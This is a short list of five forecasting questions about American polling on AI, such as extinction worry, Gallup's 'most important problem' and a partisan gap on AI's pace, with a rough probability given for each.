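Each of these repeats or adapts an existing question, so the answer would be comparable with something.

1. Will at least 25% of a representative sample of 1,200 or more American adults name AI when asked to list three likely causes of human extinction? (About 35% likely. The Observatory's own sample doesn't count.)
2. Will technology and AI together average at least 5% in Gallup's question about the most important problem over any three consecutive months of 2028? (About 30%.)
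3. Will more than 46% of Americans, the highest figure so far, tell YouGov that they are concerned about AI ending the human race, in exactly the words it used in April 2023? (About 60%.)
4. Will the gap between Democrats and Republicans who say AI is developing too fast, about 25 points in October 2026, exceed 35 points in the same AP-NORC question? (About 25%.)
5. If a pollster re-interviews people who called extinction from AI likely, will at least 70% of them say so again six months later? (About 50%. Nobody has published such a result, so there is no record to go on.)
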